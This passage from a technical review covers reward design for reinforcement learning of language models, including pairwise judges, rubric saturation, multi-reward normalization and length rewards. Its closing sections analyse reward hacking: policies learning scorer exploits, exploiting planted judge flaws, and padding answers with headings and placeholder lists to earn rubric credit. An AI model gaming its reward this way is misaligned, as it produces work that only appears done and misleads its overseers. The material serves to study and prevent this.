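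Some judging errors harm training much less than others. Yu proves that position bias leaves the expected update unchanged if the order of presentation doesn't depend on the policy's actions. In LunarLander, the final return was 262 with correct comparisons. With about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, it was 250 when the errors came from position bias and 258 when they fell on near-ties. When errors were equally likely on any pair, it dropped to 70.

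Ranking all the answers in a single call takes the least compute. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 86.8% of the time when it ranked answers in a list, and 80.5% when it scored them separately. But of the three list formats that Wang and colleagues tried, the single call was the most sensitive to the order of the answers. *RewardAnything* (2025), which also scores and ranks a whole group in one call, warns that Elo ratings, the chess system for turning wins into scores, are often unstable when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

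*GOPO* (2026) replaces a reward model's scores with their ranks within the group and reports higher rewards than GRPO throughout training. Ranking removes the effect of uneven gaps between scores, but it can't recover differences the scores have lost, so answers with equal scores still get equal ranks.

### Training runs that compare the formats

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to plan trips, write research reports and do other open-ended tasks. A judge scored each answer in a group separately, and as the policy improved, the scores clustered in a range such as 0.8 to 0.9. Scores for the same answer varied from one call to the next about as much as scores for different answers varied from each other.

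One alternative is a seeded knockout tournament. The judge first compares each answer with an anchor answer, which the policy writes without random sampling. The results set the seeding, so that strong answers don't eliminate each other early. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. On trip planning, with groups of eight answers, the tournament gave a win rate of 32.5% against reference answers. Comparing every pair gave almost the same rate, 32.9%, but took twice as many comparisons.

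In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached 41.8% on trip planning when trained with the tournament and 16.4% when trained with GRPO on separate scores. The scoring method may not explain the whole gap, because the tournament judge received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave separate scores received only the final answer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Tournament-GRPO*, keeping the judge, the training data and the number of rollouts the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and tested it on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the data.

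| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | Score after one pass | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Every pair compared | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout, repeated three times | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout, repeated four times | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparing answers did better on average than scoring them separately, but each row of results comes from single runs, and the best number of repeats changed between the two passes. One of the five methods based on separate scores reached 50.7 after the second pass, the same as comparing every pair. Separate scoring also took about an eighth of the time. The model that judged the final test had also supplied training rewards, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular biases.

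*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of two rewards for general chat. One was a judge's score from 1 to 10, and the other was 1 if the answer beat a reference answer from GPT-4o and 0 if it didn't. The 1-or-0 reward raised the average over six measures from 35.8 to 39.9 for a Llama model and from 63.0 to 67.0 for a Qwen model. For both models, though, the 1-to-10 score did better on two of the six measures, including creative writing.

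### Good enough, or only better than the others

As with Pref-GRPO's pictures, win rates can't show whether the policy is improving or when to stop training, because eight poor answers get the same set of rewards as eight excellent ones. Yang and colleagues relied on outside tests for this reason. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that no policy can raise a group's total reward, because the win rates in a group have a fixed sum. GRPO still gets a gradient from the win rates, which trains the policy to produce answers that beat the others in their group.

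Counting wins also leaves out the size of each win or loss. In an example from Yu, one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The second action wins 90% of comparisons although it loses 1.1 points on average. Clipping rewards favored the reckless trading strategy for the same reason.

Comparing every answer with a fixed reference restores an absolute standard, but the reference has to suit the policy's ability. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to reward research reports. In the first, a judge marked each criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the reports scored close to 1. The second scored each report by whether it won, tied or lost against one by a stronger model. The policy's reports nearly always lost, so the rewards fell towards 0.

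In the version they kept, the judge sees both reports and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The policy's share of the combined score then sets the reward:

| Policy's share of the combined score | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.425 | 0 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 |

This gives partial credit to reports that approach the reference but are still worse than it. A report that matches the reference earns the full reward, so the reward saturates again once the policy's reports match it.

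## Rubrics and combined rewards in which some parts are already at their maximum

The judge in *QUEST* scores each report on several criteria and then combines the scores into one reward. Many training runs do something similar, either with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or by adding separate rewards, such as one for a right answer and one for the required format. The total can then be far from its ceiling even when some of its parts have reached theirs.

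### How a list of criteria becomes one number

When each criterion is a yes-or-no question, the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

r = Σ wⱼeⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and eⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a judge checks four summaries against three criteria with weights of 1, 1 and 2.

| Summary | Readable (1) | Short enough (1) | States the main finding (2) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
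|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.51 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 0.50 | −0.90 |

*CoCA* (2026) points out that a response's distance from the group's mean reward is exactly the sum, over the criteria, of each criterion's weight times the response's distance from the group's average on that criterion. Summary B gains 0.25 relative to the mean for stating the main finding and loses 0.19 for being too long. Readability contributes nothing because all four summaries are readable, so B's reward is 0.06 above the mean.

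A larger weight can't change that. If readability had a weight of 10 instead of 1, all four rewards would move closer together, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages would stay the same. *RuACT* (2026) makes this argument for any criterion that all or none of a group's responses meet, and measures how common such criteria are. While a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, every response in the group met the criterion in 35.7% of cases, and no response met it in another 25.2%. Three quarters of the groups had both kinds of criteria. A group's rewards can therefore vary considerably even when most of its rubric has no effect on the update.

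A criterion that seven of eight responses meet still affects the update. The size of its effect depends on whether the algorithm adds up the parts of the reward before or after normalizing.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO adds the rewards together before normalizing within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two rollouts per group. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, even though the difference is larger in the second. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole batch. Before the rescaling, the advantages in the second group are twice as large as in the first.

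The paper also claims that GDPO can learn from a group of three rollouts whose totals are all 1, if the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. This is wrong when the rewards have equal weights, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Groups with equal totals can give a signal if there are three or more rewards, or if the weights differ.

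On a tool-calling test, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When training used the summed reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the model used the right format 0% of the time.

The experiments on competition maths combined a reward for a right answer with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. With either algorithm, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell while it did so. Giving the length reward less weight was an unreliable remedy. On a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly did. Paying the length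 reward only for right answers worked better:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on AIME (%) | Answers over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length reward for any short answer | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length reward for any short answer | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only for right answers | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only for right answers | 57.7 | 12.3 |

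Only the last version beat the untrained model. Under the first rule, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long right one, so a policy can maximize the easy reward while doing worse on the hard one.

### A format reward at 0.98 and a correctness reward at 0.4

Separate normalization has a drawback near the ceiling. It brings every reward on which a group disagrees to the same spread, including one that the policy has almost mastered. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, correct for this with a method called SA-MRPO. It normalizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then multiplies the result by

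weight × (1 − s)^γ

where s is the reward's saturation, meaning its average over the batch as a fraction of the distance from its lowest to its highest value. The exponent γ sets the strength of the correction, and γ = 0 gives GDPO.

Suppose the format reward averages 0.98 over a batch and the correctness reward averages 0.4. With γ = 1, format is multiplied by 0.02 and correctness by 0.6, so format's weight relative to correctness is a thirtieth of what it would be under GDPO. Now take a group of eight rollouts with three right answers, one of which fails the format check because of a missing tag. The table gives the advantages under each method, scaled so that correctness has a weight of 1.

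| Rollout | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | SA-MRPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format (two rollouts) | +1.73 | +1.67 | +1.45 | +1.30 |
| Right, missing tag (one) | −0.58 | −1.35 | +0.16 | +1.20 |
| Wrong, good format (five) | −0.58 | −0.40 | −0.61 | −0.76 |

GRPO treats the right answer with a missing tag exactly like a wrong answer. GDPO treats it as the worst of the eight, because a lone failure in a group of eight gets a normalized score of −2.65, while being right is worth only +1.29. SA-MRPO reinforces it. The sign changes where the two parts balance:

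γ = ln(2.65/1.29) / ln(0.6/0.02) ≈ 0.21

Wang and colleagues prove the general version of this formula.

For a yes-or-no reward, such cases are rare. At a 98% success rate, 85% of groups of eight have no format failure, and format then drops out under every method. Averaged over all groups, format's multiplier under GDPO is about 0.05, compared with 0.45 for correctness. A graded reward causes trouble far more often. The length reward that Wang and colleagues used in most of their maths experiments falls from 1 at zero tokens to 0 at 4,000:

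length reward = 1 − (tokens/4,000)²

Answers of 400 and 600 tokens earn rewards of 0.990 and 0.978. These rewards are nearly saturated, but answer lengths within a group almost always differ, so separate normalization enlarges the small gaps in nearly every group.

### Accuracy gained and length given up

Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on five sets of maths problems, using three combinations of model and rewards. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, by up to 5 points. Each result comes from a single training run. On code, it raised the share of tests passed on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

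In a further comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model two or three times with each method and averaged the accuracy over four maths tests:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| SAW, which weights rewards by their relative spread | 47.4 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 | 856 |

SA-MRPO beat GDPO by 7.3 points, but its answers were about 75% longer, so part of the gain comes from being less brief. In a separate evaluation of these models, the length reward averaged 0.997 after GDPO and 0.923 after SA-MRPO. SAW is the fairer comparison because its answers were as long as SA-MRPO's. SA-MRPO beat SAW by 2.5 points, and results varied by about 2 points between runs of the same method. Reducing the influence of the length reward seems to matter more than the exact rule for doing it.

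Wang and colleagues caution that a reward's distance from its maximum is not the same as the improvement a policy can achieve. Suppose a faulty checker rejects 30% of good answers at random. The reward can then never average more than 0.7, but SA-MRPO will always count the remaining 0.3 as room for improvement. They tested something close to this by setting the length reward to zero for 30% of responses, whatever their length. Accuracy was 2.1 to 2.7 points lower than in clean runs with SA-MRPO, and 5.9 points lower with GDPO. The clean runs had gained about 10 to 12 points from training. The false headroom therefore did less damage than one might expect from the caveat, though these are single runs. At a corruption rate of 10%, no method lost more than half a point.

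The method also doesn't stop a reward that has reached its maximum from falling again. An update that improves correctness can harm the format and lower the format reward. The weight on that reward then rises again, and at γ = 1 a drop in the reward from 0.98 to 0.90 makes the weight five times as large.

### Rubric criteria with moving weights

An earlier method applies the same idea to rubrics. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy whose responses were fluent and detailed but ignored the user's request for a first-person role play. With fixed weights, high marks on many easy criteria outweighed the failure on the one that mattered.

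In their setup, a judge compares the rollouts in a group two at a time and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Focal Reward estimates how saturated each criterion is from these scores, counting the better rollouts more heavily, and multiplies its weight by

(1 − saturation + a small constant)^γ

with γ = 2. It then rescales the weights so that their total stays the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and are 95% and 50% saturated, the second ends up with about 100 times the weight of the first. SA-MRPO measures saturation over a whole batch because every prompt has the same rewards. Focal Reward measures it within each group, since each prompt can have its own rubric.

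Across three models and six benchmarks, Focal Reward beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. The improvement came on the harder criteria, which the method targets. On criteria that a 7-billion-parameter model had initially scored below 5, the average rose from 3.2 to 5.2 with fixed weights and to 5.7 with Focal Reward. On the easy criteria, both methods ended at 9.5. The gains also depend on updating the weights throughout training. Freezing them at their first values lowered the average over four benchmarks from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with fixed uniform weights (46.1).

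Changing the weights helps only if the judge still gives different responses different scores. If every response meets a yes-or-no criterion, no weight will help, and the criterion itself has to change. *RuACT* splits such a criterion into up to three narrower ones, which a model proposes, and keeps only those that some but not all of the current responses meet. The narrower criteria share half of the original criterion's weight, so the subject counts no more overall than before.

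A separate judge, scoring responses on a continuous scale, saw differences in quality on 71% of the saturated criteria, so the narrower criteria usually had something to detect. Splitting alone raised the average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 45.0 to 47.0 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 56.5 to 57.3 for one with 4 billion. On the larger model, reweighting the criteria that still varied did equally well. A control in the same study shows that the added differences in reward need to reflect real differences in quality. The refined rewards agreed with an independent judge 60.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the original rubric. A shuffled version separated slightly more responses but agreed with the judge only 53.6% of the time.

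### Rubrics that change with the policy

Another approach is to train a model to write the rubrics, so that they can become more demanding as the policy improves. In EvoLM, one such method, a single model alternates between 50 steps of learning to write better responses and 50 steps of learning to write better rubrics. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, reproduced this schedule with an 8-billion-parameter model and checked the same 100 prompts at intervals.

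| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical scores (%) | 32 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 44 |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average over five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The jump to 44% is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 prompts, but it comes from only one checkpoint.

RACE, the method Chen and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed schedule with a test for saturation. A group counts as saturated if its scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.06 and a mean above a set level. The second condition excludes groups that consistently fail the rubric, since a harder rubric would not help them. RACE tracks a running average of the share of saturated groups. When that average reaches a threshold, initially 40%, training switches from responses to rubrics. It switches back when the reward for better rubrics stops rising.

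Equal scores can also mean that the responses themselves are practically the same. RACE separates the two cases as follows:

1. Check whether a group's scores have almost no spread or whether most pairs of scores tie. If neither is true, train the policy on the group as usual.
2. If the scores are too close, measure how varied the responses are. One measure is the share of three-word sequences that don't repeat, and another is the average distance between the responses in a neural network's representation of their meaning.
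3. If both measures are low, discard the group, because a better rubric would have little to distinguish.
4. If either is high, blame the rubric. Leave the group out of the policy update, and save its best-scoring and worst-scoring responses as a pair.

The rubric writer trains on the saved pairs. It receives a reward when its new rubric widens the gap between the two responses in a pair, compared with the old rubric, and a penalty when the new rubric reverses their order.

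This procedure has two weak points. Eight equally good answers in different words would count as a failure of the rubric, because the procedure treats varied wording as a sign of varied quality. The order of each pair also comes from the same rubric that could barely distinguish the responses. If their scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as better, and this trains the rubric writer to agree with an arbitrary choice. However, only about 5% of the pairs were near-ties.

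In an appendix, Chen and colleagues examine where the identical scores come from. Of 32,653 groups scored during RACE's training, 24.5% had identical scores. In 95.5% of those, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and in only 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less. They conclude that the signal almost always disappears because every response meets the criteria, rather than because every response fails them. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the figures imply that about 31% of these high-scoring groups had identical scores, against about 4% of the others. The judge gives one score for the whole rubric, so some of the ties may come from a coarse use of the scale, as with other AI judges, rather than from responses that all meet the criteria.

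RACE held the share of identical groups roughly steady, between 22% and 29%, but the average spread of scores still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and needed 200 updates to the rubric writer instead of 500.

| Version | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 |
| Fixed thresholds | 72.1 |
| Fixed schedule, but with the sorting of groups | 71.3 |
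| Policy trained on all groups | 70.8 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 |

The fourth row shows that leaving out groups with exactly equal scores changes little, so the 2.2 points lost by training on all groups probably come from groups with tiny differences, which GRPO enlarges to full size. RACE's lead over EvoLM is sensitive to its settings. Its average dropped to 71.4 with shorter target lengths for the two phases, or with a lower target for the share of groups set aside.

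*RARE* (2026) reports a similar decay in a model that writes scripts. During training, more and more of the initial criteria had at least once given full credit to all eight scripts in a group. Twenty steps after the switch, runs that changed to an updated rubric produced better scripts than runs that kept the old one, in all three styles tested.

### Grading answers that are all correct

A second reward can also help in maths training when every answer in a group is correct. The checker can no longer separate the answers, but a judge can grade their reasoning. In *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a judge gives each right answer 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor issues and 1 for sound reasoning. PAPO normalizes these grades among the right answers only and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage. In a group of eight right answers, five with sound reasoning and three with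 minor issues, GRPO's advantage is zero for all eight, while the normalized grades add +0.77 for each of the five and −1.29 for each of the three.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% under the checker alone, but stayed at about 44% with PAPO. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, accuracy under the checker alone peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%, while PAPO reached 51.3%. PAPO improved the averages in all five model configurations tested.

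| Reward on Qwen2.5-7B | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 46.3 |
| Right or wrong, multiplied by the grade | 46.7 |
| Both, with grades normalized over all answers | 49.6 |
| Both, with grades normalized over right answers (PAPO) | 51.3 |

The second row complicates the explanation. In an all-correct group, the product of the two rewards equals the grade, and GRPO normalizes it to the same advantages that PAPO gives. Multiplication therefore also restores a training signal in these groups, yet it gained almost nothing. PAPO's extra benefit must originate in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where normalizing all the answers together shrinks the differences among the right ones.

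The content of the grades mattered. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the model did worse than with the checker alone. When they used response length as the grade, accuracy rose to 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. Three people who graded the same answers agreed with the judge on 94.6% of the correct ones. The checker was just as necessary. With the judge's grade as the only reward, the policy wrote longer and longer responses until the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 2.4%.

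### A length reward that penalizes right answers

A second reward can also dominate training once the first has saturated. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes this happening in a run meant to keep a 10-billion-parameter model's reasoning short. A right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. A wrong answer earned 0.

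Let p be the share of right answers in the group. Half of them earn 1 and half earn 0.5, so the group's mean reward is

p · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5) = 0.75p

A long right answer gets a negative advantage when its reward of 0.5 is below that mean:

0.5 < 0.75p, which gives p > 2/3

In a group of 16, this means 11 or more right answers. If long answers lose λ instead of 0.5, and a share q of the right answers counts as short, the threshold becomes (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − q)). The table shows each reward minus the group's mean.

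| Right answers out of 16 | Short right answer | Long right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 12 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 16 | +0.25 | −0.25 | |

In the last row, correctness no longer affects the update, and length alone drives it. Giving the length reward only to right answers helped in the GDPO experiments, but it does not prevent this, because the Metis reward already has that condition. The GDPO experiments used a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, so the length reward stops affecting the update once every answer is within the limit. The Metis reward uses the median length, which moves with the policy, so some right answers count as long however short they all become, unless their lengths tie.

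In Vollmer's run, accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps. By step 78 it had fallen to 34.3%, and the median response had shrunk from 1,122 to 676 tokens. Accuracy on a 2026 mathematics tournament fell from 42.4% at step 50 to 24.2%. The average share of correct answers had passed 56.7% by then, which means many groups were above two thirds.

The fix is one line of code, which raises any negative advantage of a right answer to zero:

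A ← max(0, A) for every right answer

Vollmer used it in later runs on code, general knowledge and tool use but did not repeat the reasoning run with it, so no direct comparison shows how much of the decline it would have prevented. It also only weakens the pressure towards short answers. In an all-correct group, the short half still gets a positive advantage and the long half gets none. Making the short answers more likely takes probability from other responses, including the long correct ones.

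## Responses that earn full marks without doing the task

Suppose a test suite gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test. A program that does what the user asked earns 1, and so does a program that only satisfies the tests. Because 1 is the ceiling, improving the first program can't raise its reward above the second's. The policy's initial probability of writing each program then largely determines which one it learns to write.

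### Two responses with the same score

For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. The starting policy solves the task 5% of the time, exploits a flaw in the scorer 10% of the time, and fails the other 85%. The solution and the exploit both earn a reward of 1, and the failure earns 0.

With a KL penalty, the closed-form optimum multiplies the probabilities of the solution and the exploit by the same factor, so their odds stay at 1 to 2. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always earns full marks, solving the task 33% of the time and using the exploit 67% of the time.

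The penalty does little to stop a policy from producing only the exploit. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty applies to producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not to abandoning valid ones. In this example, the penalty is 0.23 for a policy that produces only the exploit, compared with 0.19 at the optimum.

Without a penalty, the likelier response pulls ahead. In the simple policy used earlier for tied judge scores, each response has its own parameter z. For a response that earns 1, training raises z at the rate π · (1 − m), where π is the response's probability and m is the mean reward. Dividing the exploit's rate by the solution's gives the ratio of their probabilities, which is exp(z_exploit − z_solution). It follows that the quantity

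exp(−z_solution) − exp(−z_exploit)

stays constant throughout training. If the exploit starts out likelier, this constant is positive. The solution's parameter can then never pass a fixed level, while the exploit's can rise forever.

| Mean reward | Solution | Exploit | Exploits per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (start) | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 38% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 79% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 95% | 22 |

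The mean reward climbs from 0.15 to 0.99, yet the policy solves the task slightly less often at the end than at the start. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the path it follows. If the solution had started at 10% and the exploit at 5%, the solution would have grown to account for most responses and the exploit would have become slightly less common.

A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so real runs won't follow these numbers, but the tendency to concentrate on a few top-scoring outputs does appear in simulations. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with right-or-wrong rewards and eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse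 to the goal of maximizing average reward, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. That would preserve variety, but a solution and an exploit with the same reward would be equally likely, so the policy would still use the exploit half the time.

Experiments with planted flaws support the idea that the exploit's starting frequency matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, describes a test by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer with a certain irrelevant feature. The loss of accuracy tracked the feature's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it earned. One feature cut final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another left it at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a feature that worked only half the time.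 A response gains probability only while its average reward is above the mean, so an exploit that earns 0.5 on average becomes less likely once the mean passes 0.5.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in an AI judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as a particular tone. With that bonus, an exploit scores higher than an honest response of equal quality instead of tying with it. In six of eight runs, the policy began to exploit the feature after 68 to 478 steps. In the other two it never did, possibly because the feature was too rare to appear in its responses. Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good responses. Once it began, it spread quickly, except in one run where the model had trouble producing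 the feature even when asked.

### What an open-ended score changes

A score with no upper limit would usually give the solution and the exploit different scores. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, a lead of Δ points multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(Δ/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out producing the solution half as often as the exploit. If the solution scores 0.3 higher, it becomes about 10 times as likely as the exploit. If the exploit scores 0.3 higher, it becomes about 40 times as likely as the solution.

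When a response that does the task and one that doesn't both earn the maximum reward, their relative probabilities at the start of training determine which one the model ends up favoring. If the reward has no ceiling, the scorer's small errors can determine this instead, and training magnifies them. A sigmoid-shaped reward falls between these cases because it shrinks the difference between high scores without quite removing it.

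Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much a scorer's errors matter at each level of score. They measure a response's true quality by its rank among the reference model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let a faulty scorer rearrange those ranks. The best policy's KL divergence is the same for every rearrangement. Its average quality, which is also its win rate against the reference model, is

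∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of the response with score u. The exponential puts nearly all the weight on high scores. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets 0.7%. The table applies the formula to scorers that rank some of the responses in reverse order.

| Scorer's error | Win rate at β = 0.1 (%) | Win rate at β = 0.01 (%) |
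|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Bottom half reversed | 89.8 | 99.0 |
| Top tenth reversed | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Top half reversed | 59.5 | 51.0 |

Errors among bad responses hardly matter, but those among good responses matter more as the penalty weakens, because the policy concentrates on the very top of the ranking.

The formula assumes that no two responses tie, but the closed-form optimum also covers ties at a ceiling. If the top half of responses all tie for the highest score, the policy samples evenly from them, and its win rate cannot exceed 75% however weak the penalty is. That is halfway between the limits for a reward that ranks those responses perfectly (100%) and one that ranks them in reverse (50%).

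### Rubrics refined on strong answers

Zhang and colleagues note that rubrics easily give an excellent answer and a merely great one the same score, so they add criteria that separate such pairs. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two candidate answers and added or revised criteria to capture the difference. In a version that repeated this step, it always compared the two highest-scoring answers under the latest rubric. For one medical prompt, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

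The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from several strong models. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. The table shows the trained model's win rate against the standard Qwen3-8B on medical prompts and, from a separate test on pairs of answers, how often the stronger answer got the higher rubric score.

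| Rubric | Win rate (%) | Accuracy on stronger answers (%) | Accuracy on weaker answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Refined on four great, varied pairs | 34.4 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Ties counted as errors, so accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from random guessing. Refinement improved accuracy most on the stronger answers, which is the right place to improve it according to the theory. But the rubric that was most accurate on those answers did not produce the best policy, so accuracy on them doesn't fully explain which policy was best.

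GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates. The team chose this to keep the training signal and the final test consistent, but it means a win rate partly measures agreement with GPT-4.1. The score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Repeated, varied refinement delayed the decline substantially but did not prevent it.

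### A training reward of 98%

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded a rubric reward that saturated while quality fell. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench not used in training.

The scores from GPT-4o-mini and the stronger judge both rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%. The reward on the training rubrics averaged 98% over those last 200 steps. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria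 about structure but added little content.

The two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the policy had learned to score well with GPT-4o-mini in particular. If one judge had simply scored every response higher by a fixed amount, the two curves would have risen and fallen together.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this one rubric criterion at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had credited for the first time since the previous check. Three frontier models examined the same answers, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

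| Training judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise could occur without new exploitation, because a judge's random errors make up a larger share of what it newly credits once real improvement runs out. But on HealthBench, the policy did get worse under the weak judge. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge it was still improving at the end.

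The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges credited a criterion when an answer met only part of it, implied something without stating it, or was only on a related topic. Both judges made these errors in almost the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A better judge cannot help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the policy trained under the strong judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

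About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. The policy met fewer than half of the content criteria, so the total reward was far from its ceiling. The ties arose within single criteria. Each criterion has its own ceiling, so an answer that mixes a required fact in with doubtful claims gets the same credit for that fact as one that states it plainly.

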